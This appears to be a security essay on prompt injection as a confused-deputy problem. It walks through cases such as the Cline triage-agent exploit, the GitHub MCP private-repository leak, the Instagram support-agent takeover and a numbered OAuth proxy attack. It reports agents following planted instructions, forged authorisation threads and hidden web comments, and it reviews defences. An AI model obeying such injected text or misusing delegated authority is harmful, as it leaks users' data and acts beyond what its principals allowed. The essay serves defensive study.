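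The rule would make the agent much less useful. The agent could no longer add a meeting to Alice's calendar when the message proposes one, or look up an old invoice to answer a supplier's question. If it read ten messages from ten people, it would keep only the privileges that all ten share. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, a news article on the post, reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would massively limit what agents can do.

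### An agent that sorted bug reports

Cline, an open-source AI coding tool with millions of users, ran an agent with far more privileges than the people whose text it read. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), written by the security researcher who discovered the weakness, describes what followed.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent to sort incoming GitHub issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue. The setup pasted the issue's title into the model's prompt, and the model had tools to edit files and run commands.

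Khan tested the weakness on a copy of the project, using an issue title written to look like an error message, with an instruction to install a piece of software first. The model installed it in every test, and the installation ran Khan's own code before the model could inspect it.

The maintainers had limited the agent by giving it a GitHub token with narrow permissions. But the agent's job shared a cache, a store of files saved for reuse, with another automated job that published a nightly test version of Cline. An attacker who controlled the agent could plant altered files in the cache for the nightly job to run. That job's publishing credentials also worked for Cline's regular releases. In Miller's terms, the agent had no permission to publish software, but it had the authority to cause a release.

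Khan reported this privately on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, and published the findings on 9 February after getting no substantive reply. Cline removed the agent that day. It also said it had replaced its publishing credentials, but staff had deleted the wrong token and left an exposed one active. On 17 February somebody used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which installed a second program, OpenClaw, on users' machines. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later.

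Nobody has confirmed that the intruder got the token through the issue-sorting agent. Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly job's records from 31 January to 3 February and calls the agent the most obvious way in. Khan advised Cline to remove the agent's tools for running commands and editing files, which it did not need to sort bug reports. The rule David C quotes would also have removed them, since a stranger who files an issue isn't allowed to run commands on Cline's machines.

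### Attacks that a clear boundary would not stop

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that even a future model that reliably separated instructions from data would not be enough to prevent prompt injection. In one example, an email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The statement about approval is information the agent needs to do its job, and if it is true, the agent should arrange the refund. An agent that let no outside text affect its actions would be safe from a false claim of approval, but it would also ignore genuine approvals.

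Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting, which depend on the sender, the receiver, the person concerned, the type of information and the conditions under which it may pass. The paper applies the same test to an agent's actions. An attacker can then succeed by giving the agent false information about one of these factors, such as a forged approval, that would make the action appropriate if it were true.

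Let *o* be everything the agent can observe when it must act, including the results of any checks. Suppose *o* can arise both when the action is appropriate and when an attacker has faked the evidence. The agent cannot tell these situations apart, so it acts with the same probability *p* in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. Making the agent more cautious lowers the first probability but raises the second by the same amount.

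The proof is correct and almost trivial. Its practical importance depends on how often an agent faces two such situations, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge the theorem doesn't establish. If the agent can ask the head of department, the two situations no longer look the same and the theorem doesn't apply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect the problem to become more common as people supervise agents less, because attackers can invent unlimited new contexts and each method of checking covers only some of them.

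They also tested an email assistant whose user had asked only for something like a summary, so it should not have sent any mail. A second model wrote emails meant to make the assistant reply anyway and revised them in response to a judge's comments, in three separate runs of up to 15 attempts each. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common trick was to include a quoted thread with a forged earlier message from the user, saying that the assistant could handle such replies. The best emails, sent unchanged to three other models, worked between 63.3% and 92.6% of the time.

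These figures come from an agent whose developer told it to act directly, without asking the user whether to send. The agent also had no way to check whether the user had written the quoted message, though a search of the user's sent mail would often reveal a forgery. The experiment still shows that looking for suspicious wording is a weak defence. Two of Meta's detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing, at distinguishing emails with a false claim of authorisation from near-identical emails without one. A model trained to resist injection sent more unauthorised replies than the model it was based on.

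Another of their experiments involved no attacker. A colleague's email asked the assistant to do an internal task, which the user had authorised, and to send a message to an outside contact, which the user had not. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of 100 scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed sign-off, the rates fell to 12% and zero. When the assistant sent the message, it used permission given for one purpose to do something else, roughly as Hardy's compiler did.

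### Hardy's conditions, one by one

The compiler became a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, a user could name a file without having any right to it, and the compiler could not specify which authority to use.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) describes a demonstration attack on an agent connected to a GitHub account through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools. The researchers set up the account for the demonstration, with several private repositories and one public repository, a project that anyone can read and file issues on. They planted an issue containing instructions in the public repository. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, the model followed those instructions, read the private repositories and published some of their contents in the public one, including the user's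 salary and a plan to move to South America. The agent's desktop program asks users to approve each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many people choose "Always Allow".

On a strict reading of Hardy, a confused deputy has authority from several sources. This agent was not one, because all of its authority came from the account's owner, whose token covered both public and private repositories. The attacker contributed only text. The agent easily fits David C's looser definition, in which a privileged component makes a request on behalf of a less privileged attacker.

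Agents that serve many people with one credential meet Hardy's stricter condition. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* describes how attackers took over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant, a case that came to light in June 2026. The attackers asked the assistant to attach their own email addresses to other people's accounts, then requested password resets. Each customer had authority over one account, while the assistant could change the recovery address on any account. Another part of Meta's system should have checked that the address belonged to the account, but the check never ran. In both cases developers or users, not the model, set up the credentials and access that the sources of authority depended on.

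In the GitHub demonstration, names were separate from permission, so any repository name that the model wrote would work if the token covered it. This separation also comes from the runtime and the tools, and developers can change it without modifying the model.

The security company Quarkslab built a mock medical assistant with a tool that accepted a patient number and returned that patient's records, whoever was asking. The researchers added an instruction that the model could look up only the logged-in patient. This stopped a direct request for somebody else's records, but a hidden comment in a web page that the patient gave to the assistant bypassed it. When they changed the tool to check the number against the login session, the same attack failed, even with the original, weaker instructions. They also suggested removing the number from the tool's input so that the model could not specify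 another patient. The check works for patients, who need only their own records, but it would not help a doctor who may open hundreds of records, because an attacker could use a hidden comment to request any of them.

A typical tool call has no field for stating whose request it serves, and therefore which authority it should use. A runtime could add one, much as Tymshare added its hats. The hats worked for the compiler because its code already kept the two purposes separate, and no file name that a user typed could turn one into the other. A language model itself introduces a weakness that the compiler did not have. It would fill in the new field after reading the same text that contained the planted issue, so the attacker could influence that field too.

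The Stack Overflow article calls an agent a confused deputy "by construction", on the grounds that ordinary language carries no record of who may do what. The phrase is accurate when a model reads text from outsiders and its runtime attaches standing credentials to whatever names the model writes. Without credentials and tools, the model can still produce a bad summary, but it has no authority to misuse. The article also calls Meta's failure "an ordinary engineering gap" and recommends taking the requester's identity from the login session, where the chat can't alter it.

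### When the tool server is the deputy

Writers on agents also use "confused deputy" for faults that don't involve the language model. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes one in a proxy server that connects many agent programs (clients) to an outside service such as a file store.

The file store uses OAuth, a standard that lets people give one program access to their account at another without sharing a password. The user approves the request on a consent page, the service sends a code to the program's return address, and the program exchanges the code for an access token. The proxy uses a single fixed ID with the file store, whichever client it is acting for. New clients can register themselves with the proxy and choose their own return addresses. An attack then goes as follows:

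1. Alice connects an honest client and approves the proxy on the file store's consent page. The file store leaves a cookie in her browser that records her approval.
2. An attacker registers another client with the proxy, gives a return address that the attacker controls, and sends Alice a link that starts a connection for this client.
3. Alice clicks the link. The proxy sends her browser to the file store under its usual ID, and the file store finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
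4. The proxy sends a code of its own to the attacker's return address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can now reach Alice's files through the proxy.

Alice approved one client, but the file store identifies only the proxy, so her approval also covers the attacker's client. The proxy can prevent this by asking for her consent itself before sending her to the file store. Its consent page must name the client, the access requested and the return address, and the proxy must record which clients each user has approved. The attack needs all four conditions: the fixed ID, self-registration, the cookie and the missing consent page. The July 2026 version of the protocol discourages the form of self-registration that the attack relies on, but proxies that still support it remain exposed.

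The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires that consent for such proxies. To prevent a related fault, it also requires a server to reject any token that was not issued for it and forbids the server to pass a client's token on to another service. Otherwise the second service might wrongly treat the token as already checked by the first.

Developers can fix these faults because the relevant facts are exact values. A client's ID is either on Alice's list or not, and ordinary code can check this without interpreting natural language. But even a flawless server would not have prevented the GitHub leak, because it received a valid token and well-formed requests. Invariant Labs says the problem was "not a flaw in the GitHub MCP server code itself". GitHub (2025) later began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for passwords and other credentials,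 but this scanning would not detect a leaked salary.

### People can be confused too

People also receive instructions and information through the same eyes and ears, and swindlers have long exploited this. The theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 involved an internal AI tool, but it began with the deception of a person, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof also applies to a bank clerk who receives a forged approval and has no way to check it, because the proof does not depend on how the deputy works. Banks employ clerks even though they can be deceived, so being open to deception does not by itself disqualify a deputy.

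People and models resist improper requests differently. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan say that a fast-food worker won't hand the cash drawer to a customer who asks for it because general instincts, social learning and job-specific training together help people recognise when a request is out of place. They think today's models handle context badly. A summary from the Berkman Klein Center quotes them as saying that models' overconfidence and eagerness to please are "training choices", while resistance to prompt injection "requires fundamental advances in AI science". On that view, developers could close part of the gap now by training models differently.

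Attackers can also practise on a model more easily than on a clerk. Khan rehearsed on a private copy of Cline's project until the attack worked, without alerting anyone. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a model refine attack emails against one assistant, and those emails often worked on others. A swindler has to start again with each new clerk, and a suspicious clerk may warn colleagues. The Instagram attack ran for about six weeks, and Stack Overflow's article suggests that a human support worker would have balked at a stranger redirecting a celebrity's recovery email. Companies had often relied on that kind of judgment without writing it down as a rule or building it into their software, so they lost the check when they replaced the worker with an agent.

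Even so, banks limit how much one clerk can pay out and require a second signature for large sums, rather than relying on the clerk's judgment alone. Those limits work even if someone has fooled the clerk, and a runtime can impose the same ones on a model.

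## The view that models can learn whose instructions count

Banks limit what clerks can pay out, but they also train them to recognise suspicious requests. AI developers similarly try to train models to give some sources' instructions more weight than others', to treat tool output as information rather than instructions, and to tell the user when a document contains suspicious instructions. This requires a model that reliably uses the markers showing where each piece of text came from, but not a separate channel for instructions.

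### Ranking instructions by source

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, proposed the ranking that OpenAI's later work builds on. The developer's instructions, known as the system message, come first, then the user's, then anything a tool returns. A lower-ranked instruction can be aligned or misaligned with those above it. If a developer sets up a model to sell cars, a customer's request that it speak Spanish is aligned, and the model should comply. An order to sell a car for a dollar is misaligned, and the model should ignore it or refuse.

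For aligned instructions, the researchers took a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", split it into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. A second model, which they rewarded for misleading the first, wrote injections to hide in search results. The training made GPT-3.5 Turbo much harder to attack, even with kinds of attack absent from the training examples, but the model also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

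Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in web pages and other tool output as misaligned. They acknowledged that a model that never followed lower-ranked text would be far less useful. If Alice asks her agent to carry out the steps in a colleague's email, for example, it has to act on instructions that a tool returned.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) states the ranking as a rule about sets. *B* is the set of responses still allowed, initially every possible response. For each source, in order of rank, *C* is the set of responses that satisfy its instructions. If *B* and *C* overlap, the overlap becomes the new *B*. If they don't, *B* stays the same and the model ignores that source's instructions.

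Read literally, this rule can require the model to obey a stranger. Suppose Alice asks for a summary of her mail, and a stranger's message asks the agent to forward her bank statement. One response can do both, so the sets overlap and the rule requires the model to forward the statement. The rule prevents this only if Alice's request also means "and send nothing". The 2024 paper classifies unrelated instructions as misaligned, which solves the problem in principle, but the model still has to work out what Alice's short request rules out.

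The ranking also depends on correct labels. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) compares several ways to mark a passage's rank, from special markers at its start to signals that the model receives again at its intermediate layers. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training makes labeling mistakes more harmful, because the model gives more influence to any text with a privileged label. If a runtime labels a stranger's text as the user's, a well-trained model may be more likely to obey it.

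### Training against an attacker

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each task had a high-ranked instruction (such as never revealing a PIN), an empty slot for a lower-ranked message, and a short program to check the response. An attacking model wrote a message for the slot, saw whether the defending model failed, and revised the message within a fixed number of tries. As the defender improved, the attacker had to find harder messages.

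The researchers kept the tasks simple so that a failure would reflect confusion about whose instructions rank higher rather than a hard problem. They used programs as judges because a model in training can learn to exploit the errors of a language-model judge. They also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure. When they left these requests out, the model's helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

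The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of robustness from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score rose from 0.44 to 1.00 on OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test, but only from 0.88 to 0.91 on CyberSecEval 2, a public test. Science and mathematics scores hardly changed. In ordinary chat, judges preferred its answers over an older model's 66% of the time, down from 71% before the training.

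OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a much larger version, in which an attacker and a varied group of defenders train together. The attacker earns a reward for a successful attack, and the defenders for resisting it and finishing their original task. In a reconstruction of a public attack competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, and human attackers succeeded in 13%. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user tries to override higher-ranked instructions. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, instructions hidden in material the agent reads, which are the danger to Alice, succeeded 3.77% of the time.

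### The laboratories' own figures

Developers publish such results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. They usually give an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model attempts the forbidden action, whether or not anything then stops it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports a rate of 0.21% for hidden instructions written by automated attackers, down from 3.77% for Sol.

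Both OpenAI and Anthropic also report results from a test by the security company Gray Swan, which draws on the public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) recounts that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and no model resisted them all. Gray Swan picked about 1,800 attacks that worked on several models and used them to estimate how often an attacker would succeed at least once in a given number of attempts. For 15 attempts, the estimate was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September gives 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 over 15 attempts and 0.1% for a single attempt. The comparison between the two companies' models is rough because they had different safeguards switched on.

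A fixed set of attacks cannot show how well a model resists new ones, so Anthropic also tested coding and screen-based computer use with Shade, a Gray Swan program that improves its attacks through practice. For web browsing, Anthropic used attacks that professional testers had developed against an older model. The extra safeguards in the last column inspect tool results before the model acts on them and, in the browser test, also block dangerous tool calls.

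| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% |
| Web browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |

Every successful attack behind the 56.87% came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which receives the requests that a filter flags as likely to be risky cybersecurity work. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and failed on none. That is good evidence that newer training helps, but the filter determined which requests Fable answered, so they may have been the easier ones. Users of the product are also exposed to the older model's failures.

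Anthropic thinks the stronger attacker has an unrealistic advantage, because it practised on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, though some do if the project is public, as Cline's was. The figures are also one version old, since Anthropic released the next model on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

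These rates don't measure whether the model warned anyone. In a test by the software vendor Reco, Claude Opus 4.8 pointed out injected instructions and explained why it was declining them, while Fable 5 returned an empty reply 61% of the time. Both scored about equally well on safety, but Alice wouldn't learn from an empty reply that somebody was trying to rob her.

### Cheaper models

The newest flagship models do not handle all support tickets. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), a paper mainly about the software that runs agents, summarises a test of 27 models in which injected text presented a forbidden action as a step needed to finish the user's task. The mean attack success rate was 0.603 for 12 low-cost models and 0.189 for 15 flagship models. Individual rates ranged from 0.000 for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro to 1.000 for GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air.

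These rates count attempts in a sandbox, an isolated test environment with mock tools and destinations, so they don't measure actual theft. The two averages also have no paired confidence interval, a range showing how much of the gap between the groups could be due to chance when both face the same attacks. Each group had some models with very high rates, and a different choice of models could have moved either average considerably, so the results don't show that low-cost models in general are three times as easy to fool.

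The wording of the attack also mattered a great deal. In separate runs, Mellafe Zuvic compared a crude demand with a task-related version of the same attack. The rate rose from 0.027 to 0.459 for Mistral Large and from 0.283 to 1.000 for GLM-4.7. A developer who had tried only the crude version on Mistral Large would have thought the model nearly safe. One author wrote all the attacks in these runs, and each took place in a single exchange, so they may not represent what a persistent attacker could do.

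A low-priced model can still be well trained. GPT-5-Mini, a small model, improved a great deal in OpenAI's experiment. In Anthropic's stronger coding test, attacks succeeded in 19.47% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 5 and 90.93% on the higher-tier Claude Opus 5, although some of the Opus failures came from the older model that stands in for it.

### Attackers who adapt

The main evidence against relying on training comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Some defences relied on careful instructions to the model, and others on training, separate detectors, or checks that defenders meant to keep secret from attackers.

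In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed an attack, measured how close it came to succeeding, and used the result to write the next one. The researchers allowed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Over 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the 12 defences, and even the most resistant detector failed 71% of the time. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants between them succeeded in all.

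Training did no better than the other defences. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard test, and the adaptive attack raised it to 96%. Another trained defence, StruQ, failed in every case. Nasr and colleagues attribute these failures to training on collections of attacks prepared in advance. In earlier research on image recognition, training gave meaningful robustness only when it generated new attacks against the model as it learned.

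OpenAI's two 2026 projects do that, and Nasr and Xiao worked on both the adaptive-attack study and *IH-Challenge*. So the study does not show that current training fails. But Guo and colleagues also froze their finished model and trained a new attacker against it. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, then improved steadily, though much more slowly when a second model checked responses. They also paid 127 people to attack the model, with bounties for success. These people broke 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2% before the training, and 7.1% when the second model was checking. OpenAI could train on the new attacks as well, but attackers can keep practising against the released model after training has stopped.

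### Small failure rates and many attempts

An attacker who can send email can try thousands of times at almost no cost. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The probability that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%. The attacker needs only 693 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. If training reduced the success rate per attempt to 1 in 100,000, the probability of at least one success in 10,000 attempts would fall to about 9.5%, which is a large improvement but may still be too high for an agent that can empty a bank account.

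Real attack attempts are seldom independent. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 might mean that the model always fails in one scenario out of every 1,000 and never in the rest. An attacker who made 10,000 attempts in one randomly chosen scenario would then have only a 0.1% chance of succeeding at all. Actual models fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. VentureBeat reports a February 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer, failed on 17.8% of first attempts and in 78.6% of cases by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent at that initial rate, failure by the 200th would have been practically certain.

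An attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, so the probability of success rises over repeated attempts. Once a message works, the attacker can send it to many other people who use the same agent. The logs that David C recommends may reveal the attacker, but they help only if somebody reads them in time to block the sender.

### Judging an ambiguous request

Suppose Alice tells her agent to send the contract to Sam, and her address book contains two Sams. She is allowed to write to either, so a check on her authority would allow both messages. A well-trained model can read the contract to see which Sam it names. If it names neither, the model can ask Alice which one she meant.

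OpenAI tested this kind of judgment in simulated workplaces, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task could be done safely. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended result, such as an unauthorised purchase or a disclosure of private data, in 18.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. When the models also received a written policy on when to ask the user for approval, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%.

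A runtime could enforce part of such a policy by requiring Alice's approval before every purchase or message. It would then interrupt her over purchases she had clearly ordered, and people who see too many approval prompts tend to accept them without reading, as many users of the GitHub agent did when they chose "Always Allow". A model that understands the request can limit the prompts to unclear cases.

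## The view that agents should hold only references

Supporters of object capabilities would give an agent so little authority that obeying a bad instruction achieves almost nothing, so that safety doesn't depend on the model recognising the instruction as bad. The agent has no standing credentials, meaning passwords or tokens that stay valid from one task to the next, and no tools that take a name and look it up. When a task starts, the agent receives references to the things the task requires, and those references stop working when the task ends.

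The Semgrep post that criticized ambient authority also sets out this approach. For example, it suggests granting an agent permission to read one document instead of access to the user's whole Google Drive. It attributes agents' excess authority to programs that connect to a file server, a database, a mailbox and a shell, and offer the model all of their tools at once. A sentence in an email can then start a shell command, because nothing restricts a request that began in the mailbox to the mail tools.

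*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes the same change to the protocols that connect agents to each other. Each grant should state the resource, the permitted operation, any limits on values, an expiry time, whether the holder may pass it on, and any approval required. In *OCapN and Structural Authority in Agentic AI*, serefayar suggests giving each agent its own vat, as in E, and fixing the agent's outside references at creation. OCapN is a protocol for passing references between machines.

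### A number in place of a pointer

A reference in E is a pointer that the language protects. A language model reads and writes only text, so it cannot hold one.

A runtime could instead put a secret in the text, such as a long web address that opens a folder for anyone who has it. The reference would then be a password capability, which is risky to give to a model. A stranger's email might ask the assistant to end its reply with a list of the links it has been using. If the model complied, the stranger could open the folder from any computer until somebody changed the address. The secret would also be stored in the conversation log and pass through the servers of the company that runs the model.

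Dennis and Van Horn's design avoids this. The runtime keeps a C-list for the task, and the model writes only an entry's position in the list. The pseudocode below shows one way to build this design, using the makeRevocable function from the folder example.

```
table = empty, switches = empty, next = 1     kept outside the model

give(target):
    forwarder, switch = makeRevocable(target)
    table[next] = forwarder
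    add switch to switches
    next = next + 1                           numbers are never reused
    return next - 1

call(number, method, arguments):              runs for each tool call
    target = table[number]                    no such entry: fail
    for each argument declared to be a reference:
        replace its number with table[number] no such entry: fail
    answer = target.method(arguments)         no such method: fail
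    if answer is a reference:  return "item " + give(answer)
    otherwise:                 return answer as text

start of task:  give(...) for each thing the task needs
end of task:    revoke() every switch, then delete the table
```

If the model tells a stranger that it is using item 4, the stranger learns only the number 4. That number gives no access on another computer, and in another agent's table it refers to something else or to nothing. An attacker can write "item 4" in an email, and the model might act on it, but the agent already had item 4, and no text an attacker writes can add an entry to the table.

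The table therefore keeps references separate from data, and Boebert's attack works only without that separation. A model that mistakes a stranger's text for an instruction cannot undo the separation, because the references never enter the text. To share a reference with another agent, the model puts the reference's number in an argument that the tool declares to be a reference. The runtime then looks up the number and adds an entry to the other agent's table.

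If the runtime reused numbers, an old "item 2" in the conversation could end up referring to something new and more sensitive. The runtime also sends the model a short description to identify each item. A description that quotes an email's subject line contains words that a stranger chose, so it is safer for the runtime or the user to write the descriptions. Endo, a system built on Hardened JavaScript, keeps a directory of "pet names" for each agent. A pet name works much like a position in a C-list because it refers to something only within one agent's directory, but people can read it.

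### Filing three invoices

Suppose three suppliers have each emailed Alice an invoice in the body of a message, and she wants an assistant to save the invoices in her accounts folder. Her mailbox holds 20,000 messages, and her document store holds 5,000 files in 200 folders.

In the usual arrangement, the runtime stores a token for Alice's whole account. It offers the model six tools for reading, deleting and sending messages, reading and deleting files, and adding new files to folders. The model supplies the name or address in each call. One measure of the assistant's authority is the number of reachable actions, where each action pairs an operation with an existing message, file or folder. A developer could reduce that number by limiting the token to reading mail and adding files, as many services allow.

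With references, the assistant starts with four entries in its table. Entries 1 to 3 wrap the three messages, and each has a single method, which returns the text. Entry 4 wraps the accounts folder, and its only method adds a new file, so the assistant cannot list the folder, read from it or overwrite anything in it.

| Operation | Account-wide token | Token limited to reading mail and adding files | References |
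|---|---|---|---|
| Read a message | 20,000 | 20,000 | 3 |
| Delete a message | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Read a file | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete a file | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Add a file to a folder | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| Total | 50,200 | 20,200 | 4 |
| Send mail | To any address | No | No |

Suppose the second supplier's message contains an instruction to find Alice's latest bank statement and email it to an outside address. A deceived model with the account-wide token can do this in two or three calls. A model that holds only references may be equally deceived, but it has no number for the bank statement and no method that sends mail, so the attack fails without the runtime having to work out who wanted the statement.

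These totals depend on an invented mailbox and give reading a newsletter the same weight as deleting a contract. The difference between the last two columns is also smaller than it looks, because the limited token cannot send mail either and so would stop this particular theft. But if outsiders can open one of Alice's 200 folders, an injected instruction could make the model with that token save the statement there. The assistant with references can add files only to the accounts folder.

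The account-wide token still exists in the third arrangement. Most mail services don't issue references to single messages, so the wrapper around item 1 has to hold Alice's token along with the identifier of one message. Someone who broke into the runtime would get access to her whole account. The wrapper only prevents the model's output from reaching the rest of the account. This approach resembles Quarkslab's suggestion of removing the patient number from the medical assistant's tool, except that a developer can offer several messages and let the model choose among them.

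A hostile supplier could still make the model file a false copy of a competitor's invoice. A stricter wrapper could make that harder by accepting a message number instead of text and having the runtime copy the invoice. It could also accept only three files. Each restriction makes the assistant less flexible. If an invoice refers to a purchase order in an earlier email, the assistant cannot look it up and has to ask for another reference. Somebody also had to pick out the three messages beforehand.

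### Taking references back during a task

The invoice task is short, so revoking all access at the end is enough. But a coding agent may work for hours and need a particular file for only a few minutes. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that removes such access as soon as the reason for it has passed.

PORTICO treats the model as untrusted. An attacker can write the repository files, bug reports, documentation and tool output that the model reads, but cannot break into or bypass the runtime. Before the task starts, someone writes a contract that lists the starting resources, the extra resources the agent may request, the events that end each grant, and what is always forbidden.

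In one example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to one source file and carry it through to another. It starts with handles for the first file, that file's test, and the test command. When the model requests the second file, PORTICO finds a matching rule in the contract and issues a handle, "g0001:r1", which the model uses to read and change the file. Once the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handle from the model's menu and rejects any later attempt to use it. Only events the runtime observes can end or extend a grant, so the model cannot end one by reporting that it has finished.

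For file operations, this is very close to a C-list. The handle is an opaque label that PORTICO looks up on its own side, and it is useless outside the task. The model may still have the file's path, but it can only request access by supplying it. Unlike a plain C-list, PORTICO also checks every call against the contract.

Santos-Grueiro tested PORTICO with Qwen3-Coder 30B in 17 scenarios where forbidden resources were easy to reach, running each scenario five times. The agent violated the contract in every run with full access, 86% of runs with a sandbox, 82% with an ordinary allowlist, and none of the 85 runs with PORTICO. The same contract set PORTICO's limits and defined a violation, so the last result mainly confirms that the code enforces the contract. In 14 tasks on real Python projects, the agent committed no violations even with full access, so those runs show no gain in safety.

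To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro also ran a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. This version allowed all ten attempts to reuse access after the need had ended, while PORTICO refused all ten, a result that follows almost directly from the design. PORTICO's effect on task completion is more informative. On 37 coding tasks with five runs each, the agent finished 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO and 180 under the allowlist. In a separate set of 42 trials on real projects, it succeeded in all 42 when grants lasted for the whole task but in 31 with PORTICO, partly because some contracts ended access too early.

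When the agent could not request resources beyond those it started with, it finished 21% of the 185 runs. Santos-Grueiro chose many of these tasks because they needed something extra, so the result overstates how often an agent would fail for this reason in ordinary work. Still, it suggests that a fixed set of references suits filing invoices much better than fixing software. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long the contracts take to write. If a contract grants too much, PORTICO does too.

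Authority has to be checked when an action takes effect, because an agent may not know that its permission has ended. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), researchers withdrew an agent's authority partway through a task. When nothing signalled the change, every model usually finished the task with an unauthorised action. The models had no way to know, so this is little evidence about their character. A forwarder checks authority automatically, because every message passes through it. Santos-Grueiro adds that a runtime handling several calls at once must check the handle again just before each action. Otherwise a call it has already approved could go ahead after the revocation.

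### Signed permissions under the same name

Several systems for agents use the word "capability" for something other than a reference. In Semgrep's own proposal, the difference is small. In its sample exchange, an agent asks for permission to read a folder of quarterly reports and receives a token that expires after a set time. To read a report, the agent sends the token's identifier and a path such as "/reports/2025-Q1/summary.txt", and the server checks that the token covers the path.

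This is much safer than access to every file, and the agent must select which authority it is using. But the path is still a name that the model writes, so a hostile sentence in one report could lead the model to open any other file in the folder. By the criteria Miller and colleagues used to compare the four security models, the design has property D, no ambient authority, but lacks property A, no designation without authority. Semgrep also proposes a transition period in which servers accept calls without a token and give them the old, broad access, so the protection would start only when that period ended.

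Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, move further from references. They assume that an attacker controls the documents, tool output and messages from other agents that a model reads, but cannot forge signatures or bypass the system. The model calls tools by name, as usual, and adds a purpose chosen from a fixed list. A policy engine then checks conditions such as whether the purpose suits the tool and whether the agent has completed any required earlier step. If all the conditions hold, the engine issues a signed token, which a separate gateway checks before passing the call to the tool.

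In the sample banking policy, the token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. It specifies the action "write" and the resource "bank_account/transfers", but not the recipient, which the model writes separately. AGENTCAP therefore adds a check that the recipient appears in a source the policy marks as trusted, such as the user's request. With references, Alice would instead give the agent an object that could pay only one supplier.

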